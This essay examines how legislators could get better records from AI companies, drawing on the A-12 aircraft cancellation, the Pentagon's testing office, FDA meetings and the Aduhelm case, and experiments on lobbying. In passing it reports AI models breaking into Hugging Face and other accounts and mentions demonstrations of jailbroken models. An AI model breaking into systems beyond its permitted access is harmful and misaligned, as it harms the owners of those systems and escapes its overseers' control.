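Beach's report came out at the end of November 1990. The Navy secretary censured and reassigned two senior officers and made a third retire early. Betti resigned in December, after the Inspector General criticised him for accepting general assurances without enough scepticism. Cheney then gave the Navy until 4 January to show why he should not cancel the A-12.

Nobody could tell Cheney what the programme would cost to finish. The companies estimated $5.4 billion for development, the Navy $7.5 billion, and the Pentagon's independent cost group $10.6 billion, though the last figure included some government costs. On 7 January 1991 Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money, and the Navy terminated the contract.

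The government had paid the companies almost $2.7 billion and had received no aircraft. About half of that paid for six design and management reviews, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991). The Navy demanded the other $1.35 billion back, then agreed to wait while the companies challenged the termination. Two months later, Math and Hathaway told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had still not given GAO enough access to the analysis behind the decision to wait (*Information on the A-12 Default Termination*, 1991).

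In the court case over the A-12, the companies argued that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology that they needed for the work. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide this question without exposing military secrets, and it left both sides where they stood. The two sides settled the case in 2014.

### An independent testing office

Congress already had a partial remedy for overoptimism about weapons programmes. In 1983 it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, inside the Pentagon. The director reports to legislators each year on the progress and problems of major weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The committees and the defence secretary receive the report at the same time, so the secretary can add comments but cannot edit it first.

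The office oversees *operational testing*, in which military crews use a weapon under realistic conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that these tests are meant to show whether the weapon would be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications. The law bars employees of a major weapon's manufacturer from conducting the tests. At the Mythos demonstration for House members in May 2026, by contrast, two Anthropic employees operated the company's own model.

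The Pentagon cannot put a major weapon into full production until the office has reported on its tests. CBS News calls this a "signoff", but the defence secretary can go ahead with a weapon the office has criticised. Legislators will at least know about the criticism.

The managers of the F-35 fighter planned to finish flight-testing its final development software by July 2017. In early 2016 the office's analysts called that date unrealistic. They predicted, from the rate at which pilots had been completing test tasks, that the flights would last until at least January 2018, and the flights ended in April 2018. Christle had used a similar method on the A-12, but his estimate went to officials who could leave it out of their account to Congress. Legislators received the F-35 forecast directly, two years before the flights ended.

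The office would not have caught the A-12's cost overrun, because it tests weapons that exist and the Navy cancelled the A-12 before the companies had assembled one.

#### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He called much of its work redundant and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. News outlets gave different figures for its earlier size, but GAO's tables show 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026.

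The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, the load rose from about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cuts to almost six immediately afterwards. The programmes the office dropped include an Army aircraft intended to replace some Black Hawk helicopters, according to a letter from legislators published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

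In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's staff said they were overseeing more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure workspace they needed to oversee classified programmes.

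The staff have an interest in describing the cuts as harmful, and GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The loss of secure workspace is easier to verify, and it matters most for secret weapons, which outsiders cannot examine. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes.

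### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Pentagon had powers over the A-12 aircraft that no legislature has over an unreleased AI model. It had written the contract, received monthly cost reports, and could send auditors into the factories and demand money back. Congress could refuse to fund the aircraft. An AI company owns its model and develops it mainly with money from investors and customers, so legislators cannot stop the work by cutting a budget. The company also owes Congress no monthly report.

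Much of the A-12 case therefore has no direct equivalent in AI. AI developers have not promised the government a finished model at a fixed price, so they have no cost overrun on such a contract to hide. Customers can also try an AI model soon after its release, whereas nobody outside the programme could have tried the A-12. This helps to expose exaggerated claims about released models, but not about models that stay inside the company, such as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

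The Pentagon's failure should still worry legislators. Its leaders were surprised even though they had had legal access to the right figures for almost a year. A committee that hears from an AI company once or twice a year and has no right to see its records is less likely to notice a problem.

Christle's work suggests that such a committee should ask for records that companies already keep. He needed only a day or two with such records, and he learned more from them than Betti learned from the companies' executives. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be its logs of test runs and security incidents, which Greg Casar and his colleagues requested from OpenAI in August 2026. The committee would need a specialist to read these logs, which are harder to interpret than cost reports because the industry has no agreed index of danger to compare across models.

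That specialist should start before there is a crisis. Betti could dismiss Christle as a newcomer, and an AI company could do the same to an evaluator who arrived after an incident. METR's researchers at Anthropic have an advantage because they already know the company's systems. The terms of access also matter. At Fort Worth, the Pentagon's cost experts had to hand over their notes and hope to get them back, whereas METR can at least tell readers when Anthropic has made it remove something.

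Legislators can also ask who inside the organisation disagrees with an estimate, and why. Had they asked Cheney this about the A-12 in April 1990, he might have had to mention the billion dollars, or at least ask Betti about it. The question would work as well on an AI executive. But an executive who did not know of any disagreement could honestly answer that there was none, so the committee would also need to ask the people who ran the tests.

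## How drug companies meet regulators before submitting a drug

Drug companies also meet privately with the government about products the public cannot yet buy. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, which usually takes years of tests in people. The FDA gives advice during this process because neither side wants to learn at the end that the company ran the wrong tests. Unlike company briefings to Congress, these meetings follow a written procedure with deadlines.

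### The formal meetings

In August, FDA (2026) issued guidance setting out the current procedure for six types of meeting. FDA agreed the deadlines with the drug industry, whose fees pay for much of the agency's review work.

| Meeting | When a company asks for one | Days from request to meeting, at most |
|---|---|---|
| INTERACT | Early in development, if an unusual drug raises a problem that no existing guidance covers | 75 |
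| Type B | Before the first tests in people, before the final application, and at a few other set points | 60 |
| Type B (end of phase) | Mainly after the mid-sized trials and before the large ones | 70 |
| Type C | For subjects that the other types do not cover | 75 |
| Type D | For one or two narrow issues | 50 |
| Type A | When development has stalled, for example after a rejection, or to deal with an important safety issue | 30 |

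The company sends FDA a written request for a meeting. It lists the people it will bring and the FDA staff it wants to attend, proposes an agenda and includes its questions, normally no more than ten. FDA can refuse, for instance because the company has asked too early, but it has to give a reason. For some types of meeting, FDA can send written answers instead.

The company also sends a briefing package that summarises its data. FDA asks for actual figures, because reviewers learn too little when a company only calls a result "significant". It also wants to know whether, while a trial was under way, the company changed what it was measuring or how it analysed the results, because such changes can make a disappointing trial look like a success.

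FDA staff meet among themselves to agree on preliminary answers, which they send to the company two to five days before the meeting. If these answers are enough, the two sides can cancel the meeting, and the answers become the official record. Otherwise, they use the meeting to discuss the remaining questions. An FDA employee chairs the discussion, and nobody may record audio or video.

FDA then writes the official minutes and sends them to the company within 30 days. The minutes list what the two sides agreed on, where they disagreed and what each will do next, but are not a transcript. A company that remembers the discussion differently can object in writing. If FDA accepts the objection, it adds a correction, which also notes any disagreement that remains.

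### One drug from first meeting to application

Suppose a company has tested a new heart drug only in animals. It asks for a Type B meeting to find out whether those tests are enough to start giving the drug to people. FDA answers in writing that they are. The company tries the drug on a few dozen volunteers and then on a few hundred patients, with good results.

It now wants to run a trial with several thousand patients, and asks for an end-of-phase meeting to discuss the design. If FDA receives the request on 1 March and both sides use all the time they have, the meeting goes like this:

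1. By 15 March, FDA agrees to meet.
2. By 21 March, the company sends its package, with the results so far and a plan for a one-year trial.
3. By 5 May, FDA sends its preliminary answers. It accepts the dose but thinks the trial should last two years.
4. By 8 May, the company replies that it wants to discuss only the length of the trial.
5. On 10 May, they meet and agree on two years.
6. By 9 June, FDA sends the minutes. The company has 20 days to ask for clarification, and FDA has another 20 to reply.

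When the company has its results, it asks for one more Type B meeting to settle what the application should contain, and then applies.

The general guidance binds neither FDA nor companies, but an agreement about a particular drug carries more weight. Under FDA's regulations, if a company runs its large trials as agreed at an end-of-phase-2 meeting, FDA presumes that the tr
 design is good enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. This protects the company if FDA changes its mind about the design, but FDA can still reject the drug if the results are poor.

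FDA keeps all of this confidential while it is considering the drug. Its officials may not reveal a company's trade secrets to the public, but they may not use that rule to withhold information from the congressional committees responsible for the subject. After approving a new drug, FDA usually publishes its review documents, often including the minutes, with the trade secrets removed. If the drug is never approved, the minutes normally stay private.

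### Biogen and Aduhelm

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. The staff of two House committees investigated the approval for 18 months, read more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen, and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

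Two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June 2019. The data were incomplete and the two trials' results partly conflicted, so FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

The investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between Biogen and FDA over the next year, until Biogen applied for approval in July 2020. (The categories in their report add up to 118.) At least 66 of these contacts had no official record apart from the emails that arranged them, and FDA could not say how many contacts there had been in total. An FDA reviewer told the investigators that Biogen had kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to FDA, which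 would have written the minutes itself at a formal meeting.

FDA's statisticians doubted that the drug worked. In September 2019 one of them concluded that the data fell short of the "substantial evidence" the law requires. The working group stopped inviting the statisticians in about October, after they had raised concerns.

In November 2020 FDA asked a committee of outside experts for advice on Aduhelm. FDA and the company normally give such advisers separate documents, so the advisers can compare the company's case with FDA's assessment. For Aduhelm, FDA and Biogen wrote one document together. FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office said it would have hesitated to do so when reviewers disagreed. FDA also asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by FDA to Biogen's part of the document. The statisticians received a draft two or three days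 before their comments were due.

None of the 11 advisers voted to accept the one successful trial as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. In April 2021 a council of FDA's own experts also took an unfavourable view. FDA then switched to *accelerated approval*, which lets a company rely on an indirect sign of benefit if that sign is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For Aduhelm, that sign was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein in the brain. Dunn had told the advisers in November that FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency did not consult them again. The head of FDA's statistics office objected that the evidence did not justify any kind of approval. FDA approved the drug on 7 June, and three of the advisers resigned.

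Biogen also seems not to have told FDA about some of its doubts. FDA had suggested approving Aduhelm for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. Members of Biogen's Alzheimer's team worried that nobody knew whether the drug was safe or useful for other patients. The investigators found no sign that Biogen had told FDA this directly, and an internal document recorded that the company had "NO plan to push back". A month after the approval, amid public criticism, Biogen asked FDA to change the label to emphasise early-stage patients.

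#### How FDA and Biogen defended themselves

FDA had reviewed its own conduct after complaints from Public Citizen, a consumer group, and finished the review eight days before the approval. The reviewers concluded that the contacts before Biogen's application had been appropriate, because patients badly needed a treatment and one of the trials had looked promising. They also found that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document had been a mistake. When the House report came out, FDA said it had based the approval on a scientific evaluation of the data, according to Good Morning America. Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

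Part of this defence is reasonable. FDA holds these meetings to give advice, and frequent contact can help make sense of confusing data. Later evidence also made it more plausible that removing amyloid helps patients. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a similar drug, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. But a result for lecanemab does not prove that Aduhelm works, and neither argument justifies the missing records. Without them, FDA cannot show what its staff told Biogen in those 66 contacts, even if they did nothing wrong.

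In July 2021, the FDA's drug centre made a plan to develop rules for joint documents and train staff in recording their contacts with companies. It was still making these changes in August 2022. The 2026 guidance sets a deadline for the minutes of formal meetings but not for notes of the calls and emails between meetings, where most of the known gaps in the Aduhelm records were.

Few patients took the drug. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to people in approved studies, and Biogen's revenue from Aduhelm in 2021 was only $3 million. The company abandoned Aduhelm in 2024.

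### What companies disclose about a rejection

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a *complete response letter* explaining why. For many years it generally kept these letters confidential, so the public had to rely on the company's account. The FDA's researchers could compare the letters with the companies' accounts, so they could measure the selective disclosure that economists' models predict.

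Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, examined 61 letters that the FDA's drug centre sent between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided each letter into separate statements, such as a criticism of the safety evidence, and checked whether the company's press release contained a matching statement.

| What FDA told the companies | How much appeared in press releases |
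|---|---|
| All statements | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 FDA letters, and for another 13 they issued releases that matched nothing in the letter. In those 24 cases, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. No company published its letter, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015).

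Leaving out a statement is not always misleading. The letters averaged about 11 statements each, and a short press release cannot cover every fault in a factory's paperwork. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on a blog about FDA law, complained that the study offered many statistics and "little context". But lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting the deaths. A higher death rate can arise by chance, but reporting it takes one sentence, and doctors running other trials of the drug would want to know.

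Companies were far more willing to mention that FDA wanted a new trial. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggested that this makes a rejection sound better, because the company appears to have a clear way forward. A new trial is also expensive, so companies may have feared legal trouble if they hid the request from investors.

The researchers worked for the FDA and favoured publishing the letters, and outsiders could not check their matching against the original letters. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), by a second group of FDA researchers, later found even less disclosure when the agency had refused to begin reviewing an application. Companies announced 16 of 103 such refusals and disclosed 5 per cent of the reasons for them.

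#### Publishing the letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing rejection letters. The industry replied that the letters contained confidential commercial information and that releasing them would be illegal (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons for rejecting a drug.

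On 10 July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, citing the 2015 study as evidence that companies often misrepresented its decisions. According to *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), all of these letters concerned drugs the FDA later approved, and most were already public. On 4 September, the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. This was a bigger change because the public could, for the first time, compare a company's announcement with the letter while the drug was still under review.

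In *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter predicted a court challenge to the new policy, citing FDA's own confidentiality regulations. In April 2026 FDA paused the prompt releases after another firm, Covington & Burling, petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed client, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the disclosures still appeared to be on hold in November. FDA has said it plans a formal rule that would allow it to publish the letters, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. A formal rule would be harder to abandon than the existing policy, which FDA adopted by press release.

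### What legislators could borrow

The FDA is in a much stronger position with drug companies than legislators are with AI companies. A drug company needs the agency's approval and must eventually submit its trial data, so reviewers may well find a problem that the company hid at an early meeting. An AI company does not need a legislator's permission to release a model. The FDA also employs doctors, chemists and statisticians to assess drugs, while a congressional committee may have one aide who understands AI.

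Drug companies usually request meetings with the FDA to get advice, and they will get bad advice if they describe their drug inaccurately. An AI company that offers Congress a briefing is more often trying to inform or persuade, so it has less to lose by leaving out a weakness.

FDA's expertise and its power to refuse approval did not prevent the failures over Aduhelm. Statisticians at the agency saw the problem, but its neuroscience office worked around them. Legislators need good records even more than FDA does, because they will often have to ask someone else what a company's answer meant. Several of FDA's procedures would help them, and none requires the power to approve a product.

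The list of written questions is the easiest part of the FDA process for legislators to copy. At FDA the company writes the questions, but here legislators would write ten and send them to the AI company a few weeks before a briefing. If the company replied in writing, staff could show any unclassified answers to an outside expert and use the meeting to follow up on weak answers. Legislators could also adapt FDA's question about changes during a trial and ask whether the company had altered a safety test after seeing early results. Before the Mythos demonstration, members could have asked how many programs Anthropic had tried the model on and how often it had failed.

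The FDA's minutes are a useful model because they can be kept secret. The agency forbids recordings and may keep the minutes private for years, but both sides have the same account of what they agreed. A committee aide could write a one-page record of each briefing and send it to the company for correction. A record of Altman's meetings with senators in July 2026 would show whether he mentioned the other accounts that OpenAI's models had broken into.

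A list of contacts would have to include telephone calls and emails. If Congress recorded only its official briefings, a company could leave sensitive matters for a call the next day. FDA told its staff to document "substantive" calls but did not define the word, so staff had to decide what counted. Legislators could avoid this problem by listing every contact about an unreleased model, with the date, the people involved and the subject. An aide can do that in a minute, whereas House investigators needed documents from both FDA and Biogen to reconstruct the Aduhelm contacts.

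FDA's practice of publishing records later is harder to adapt to AI briefings. FDA can publish much of its file once it approves a drug. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the release of a model, when some of the reasons for secrecy disappear. But a rule tied to release would not cover models that companies don't release, much as FDA's practice long left the public uninformed about rejected drugs. For example, notes of a briefing about the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face would stay private indefinitely unless the rule also set a fixed date for publishing them.

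## Whether briefings change legislators' minds, and in whose favour

Better records would show what a company told legislators, but not whether the briefing changed what they did. To find that out, a researcher has to compare legislators who heard a briefing with similar ones who did not. Comparing members who chose to attend with those who stayed away would be misleading, because a member who comes to a demonstration of Mythos probably cared about AI already. In a few American state legislatures, political scientists have avoided this problem by choosing at random which legislators to brief.

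### An experiment with veterans' bills

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings made members of a state legislature more likely to support a bill. He worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. The experiment covered 16 bills meant to help veterans and 76 members of the lower house. Zelizer briefed each member privately on four randomly chosen bills, using a short report on the problem, the current law and the likely cost. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

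In the experiment, Zelizer explained the bill to the member in 304 pairs of a member and a bill, and gave no briefing in another 912. Members cosponsored the bill (publicly added their names to it) in 13.5 per cent of the briefed pairs and 8.1 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 10 percentage points. The briefed pairs produced 41 cosponsorships, about 16 more than they would have at the lower rate, or one more for every five members Zelizer briefed.

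Conditions in this legislature probably favoured a large effect. It had abolished its veterans' committee, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so members had few other sources of information. Few politicians want to oppose veterans, and cosponsoring a bill takes little effort. Only six of the 16 bills reached a vote of the full house.

One bill contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings pointed out its flaws. Members who heard about the flaws were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had already corrected the error. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that legislators respond to bad news as well as good, and that they lose useful information when a briefer omits the bad news.

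Zelizer's doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports that briefings had little effect on members who rarely supported the sponsor's other bills, but roughly doubled cosponsorship among members with an average record of supporting the sponsor, from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. This difference between members is less certain than the overall increase, because Zelizer could not assign their past records at random. If it is real, briefings mostly help legislators act on views they already lean towards, and can push the two sides further apart.

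Zelizer also combined this experiment with a second one and estimated that having an officemate who had attended a briefing was nearly 80 per cent as effective as attending one. An AI company's briefings may therefore influence members who never meet its staff.

In another of his experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills chosen at random. Support for those bills rose most among members who were not in the sponsor's party. A company gives up the chance of this kind of cross-party discussion when it briefs only one party, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei was due to do with Senate Banking Republicans in February 2026.

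### When a lobbyist does the briefing

Unlike an AI company, Zelizer was not selling a product. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures. The first experiment measured support by cosponsorship, and the others measured it by posts on Twitter.

| What the lobbyist did | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it | Estimated effect, in points |
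|---|---|---|---|
| Met members to discuss 16 veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
| Emailed members about two education programmes | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
| Emailed and posted information about the same programmes a year later | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
| Emailed members about student aid | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. The first experiment took place in the legislature where Zelizer had worked, and the lobbyist was a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to a different random group, where support was 26.7 per cent. Much of the difference in support arose because the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills. The corrected estimate of the staffer's effect is 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

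Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators find neutral staff more credible than lobbyists, but their experiment does not establish this. The estimates for the staffer and the lobbyist are only about 5 points apart, with a margin of error of roughly 7. Greater trust in neutral staff would fit Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which a listener discounts a speaker with a known bias.

These results are only a rough guide to AI briefings. An email about college funding is much easier to ignore than a live demonstration of a model breaking into software. The lobbyists also made their case late, when the bills were largely written. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may have more effect earlier, when legislators are deciding which problems to address and what a bill should contain. AI companies often brief committees at that stage.

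The setting may matter too. For Grose, Lopez and colleagues' *Social Lobbying* (2022), a lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. It asked to meet one group in their offices and another in a restaurant, and did not approach the third. At the meetings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and say so on social media.

One experiment compared lobbying legislators at a restaurant, lobbying them in their offices and leaving them alone. Legislators in the restaurant group backed the policy over 25 points more often than those in either of the other groups, according to the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. Office meetings did no better than leaving legislators alone. Camp and colleagues cite an effect of 12 points from the same experiment, and the two figures may differ in how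 they count legislators who declined a meeting.

A social media post is a small favour, and one of the four researchers is a partner at a lobbying firm, which benefits if people believe lobbying works. The result still casts doubt on judging influence from official briefings alone. A dinner with a chief executive might influence a senator more than a slide presentation to a committee, and would be even less likely to leave a record.

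Campaign donations can help donors get access to senior people in congressional offices. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors. The group told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors, and those offices made senior people available three to four times as often as the other offices. The experiment did not measure what legislators did after the meetings.

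### Helping allies do more

A company can also change policy without changing anyone's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff try to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their aim is to persuade. They argue that the real shortage in a legislator's office is time, and that lobbyists supply research, speeches, draft amendments and news of what other members are planning.

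Suppose a senator's staff have 100 hours and the senator wants a fifth of their work to go to AI. They spend 20 hours on AI and 80 on everything else. If a company gives them a finished speech that saves ten hours, they can do the equivalent of 110 hours of work. A fifth of that is 22 hours, so they do only two more hours of work on AI and eight more on other issues. Staff whose senator wants 60 per cent of the work to go to AI would put six of the ten hours into it. The company therefore gets more from helping its keenest allies than from helping less committed senators.

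The company does better still by offering help that the office can use only for work on AI. Suppose it contributes an hour for each hour that the first senator's staff put in. If they still spend 20 hours, AI gets 40 hours of work. If they respond to the offer by spending 25, AI gets 50 and other issues get 75 instead of 80. The office then gives the company's concern higher priority at the expense of other issues, even though the senator's opinions have not changed.

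Hall and Deardorff's theory fits some of the AI briefings. The House Homeland Security Committee was already worried about Chinese companies copying American models when Anthropic and OpenAI supplied information on the subject. But the theory predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach undecided legislators, and in 2023 many senators came to the AI briefings with no settled view. It also assumes that legislators can easily tell what a lobbyist wants. This can be difficult with AI developers, which may sometimes want to seem safe and at other times powerful.

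The theory also implies that a group with no money for campaigns can still get meetings if its research is useful to a legislator. This may help explain why members made time for a university's demonstration of jailbroken models.

### Learning or capture

Every useful briefing changes what a legislator believes or does, so a change alone is not evidence of capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it is harmful and would not have been adopted without the industry's influence.

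Capture through information occurs when a company's choice of facts leads legislators to a worse policy than they would have chosen with the full evidence. For example, a company might truthfully tell a committee that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with an attack. It might leave out that a user can keep trying, and that 100 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A committee that drops a testing requirement because of the first figure has made a mistake, even though the figure is true. If it would have dropped the requirement after hearing both figures, the omission made no difference.

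Outsiders can rarely run this test, because they would need to know what the company said, what it left out and what legislators would have done otherwise. They would also need to agree on what is in the public interest, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

#### What experts thought in early 2024

Those researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities and advocacy groups. In 15 of them, experts named *agenda-setting*, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them. In 13 they named direct advocacy, and in nine they named *information management*, which includes withholding facts or sharing them selectively. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence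 it had.

Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, a theory some participants had raised at Schumer's eighth forum. One expert thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government officials, who offered "genuinely helpful information" along with points that suited the company. Legislators can learn from such experts while also being influenced by them, so they cannot simply accept or reject the whole presentation.

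The interviews are good evidence of what worried informed people in early 2024, before any of the 2026 briefings, but they do not measure how often each kind of influence worked. The researchers showed interviewees a list of possible methods, which may have prompted some answers, and they did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Only one interviewee was a serving congressional staffer.

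#### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances. The most common accompanying argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

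The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles about AI policy, mostly from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second.

Identifying an instance also took judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which can correct mistakes, but another team might still reach different answers.

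The count does not measure whether a policy became worse. A private meeting can be an instance even if the official ignored everything the company said, while a successful secret meeting would be missing if no journalist discovered it. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the count alone does not support that conclusion. Their list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator might look for.

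### Evidence that companies supply in public

Federal agencies often ask for written comments before they make a rule or issue guidance, and anyone can reply. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments responding to 40 such requests about AI. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

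Universities, government bodies, advocacy groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. These results weigh against the idea that companies win arguments by overwhelming officials with technical evidence, at least in this channel.

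The number of citations is a limited measure of evidence. A company could report an important unpublished test result without citing anything, and ten weak citations can be worth less than one good one. The count also left out reports that commenters had attached. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited many more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so some companies may rely on them to cite those sources.

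Tran and colleagues point out that industry has other ways to influence policy, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. A company with striking results from an unreleased model may prefer to show them in a closed briefing, where competitors cannot read them or critics reply. Alternatively, companies may have no better evidence to offer in private, and the public comments do not show which explanation is correct.

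Nobody could do the same study of closed briefings to Congress. The researchers began with a public list of requests and could download most of the replies. They asked the agencies for the 146 missing comments under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress is exempt from that law, no public list of briefings exists, and many sessions have no transcript. A researcher could interview attendees, but senators gave conflicting impressions of the 2023 classified briefing within hours of leaving it.

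An experiment like Zelizer's would be possible if Congress and a company cooperated, but it would need many bills. If 8 per cent of members would normally cosponsor a bill and a briefing raised that to 13 per cent, a researcher would need about 600 members in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Congress has only 535 voting members. Zelizer avoided this problem by studying 16 bills at once, but there may not be 16 comparable AI bills in a session.

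### What the companies asked for

Without such an experiment, the best available clue to whom the briefings favour is what the companies wanted from the people they briefed. In June 2026, a month before his visit about OpenAI's next models, Sam Altman argued in Washington against requiring government approval of new models and for more money for government testing.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told another Senate panel that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI had much more to lose from a delayed release by then, and critics can reasonably see self-interest in the change. Taxpayer-funded testing would give OpenAI's models some official credibility, and without an approval requirement, a bad result could not by itself stop a release.

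There is also a public-interest case for what Altman wanted. An agency with too few experts might hold back a safe model for months or approve a dangerous one, and testers need money. More testing could also hurt OpenAI if the government published a poor result. Legislators can support the funding without accepting his argument against requiring approval, since an agency would need good testers whether or not models required approval.

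Anthropic went beyond making requests and drafted a bill, which leaked in October 2026. Drafting legislation is the kind of labour that Hall and Deardorff describe, because it saves a sympathetic office weeks of work. It also lets the drafter choose the definitions and exceptions, which can matter more than the bill's stated aim. Because the draft leaked, researchers can compare it line by line with any bill a member introduces on the same subject, which they could not do with an unrecorded conversation.

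Companies have also been spending more on influence, which shows how much they want to affect policy but not whether they succeed. According to their federal filings, the amount OpenAI spent on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Both spent far less than Meta, which spent roughly $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all its concerns. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. According to Birhane and colleagues, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped form a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

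Critics, including the former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, suspect that companies ask for rules they already follow, so that only their competitors have to change. The researchers also cite reports that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. If those reports are accurate, a legislator who hears a company endorse a rule at a hearing should find out what its lobbyists are telling other offices.

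Companies can point to positions that have cost them money. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands over military uses of Claude, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, and one of its executives put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Keeping a position that loses money is better evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would have more reason to give it up, though a sincere company can still be wrong about what the public needs. But giving up Chinese customers also helped Anthropic argue for export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

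### What followed the briefings

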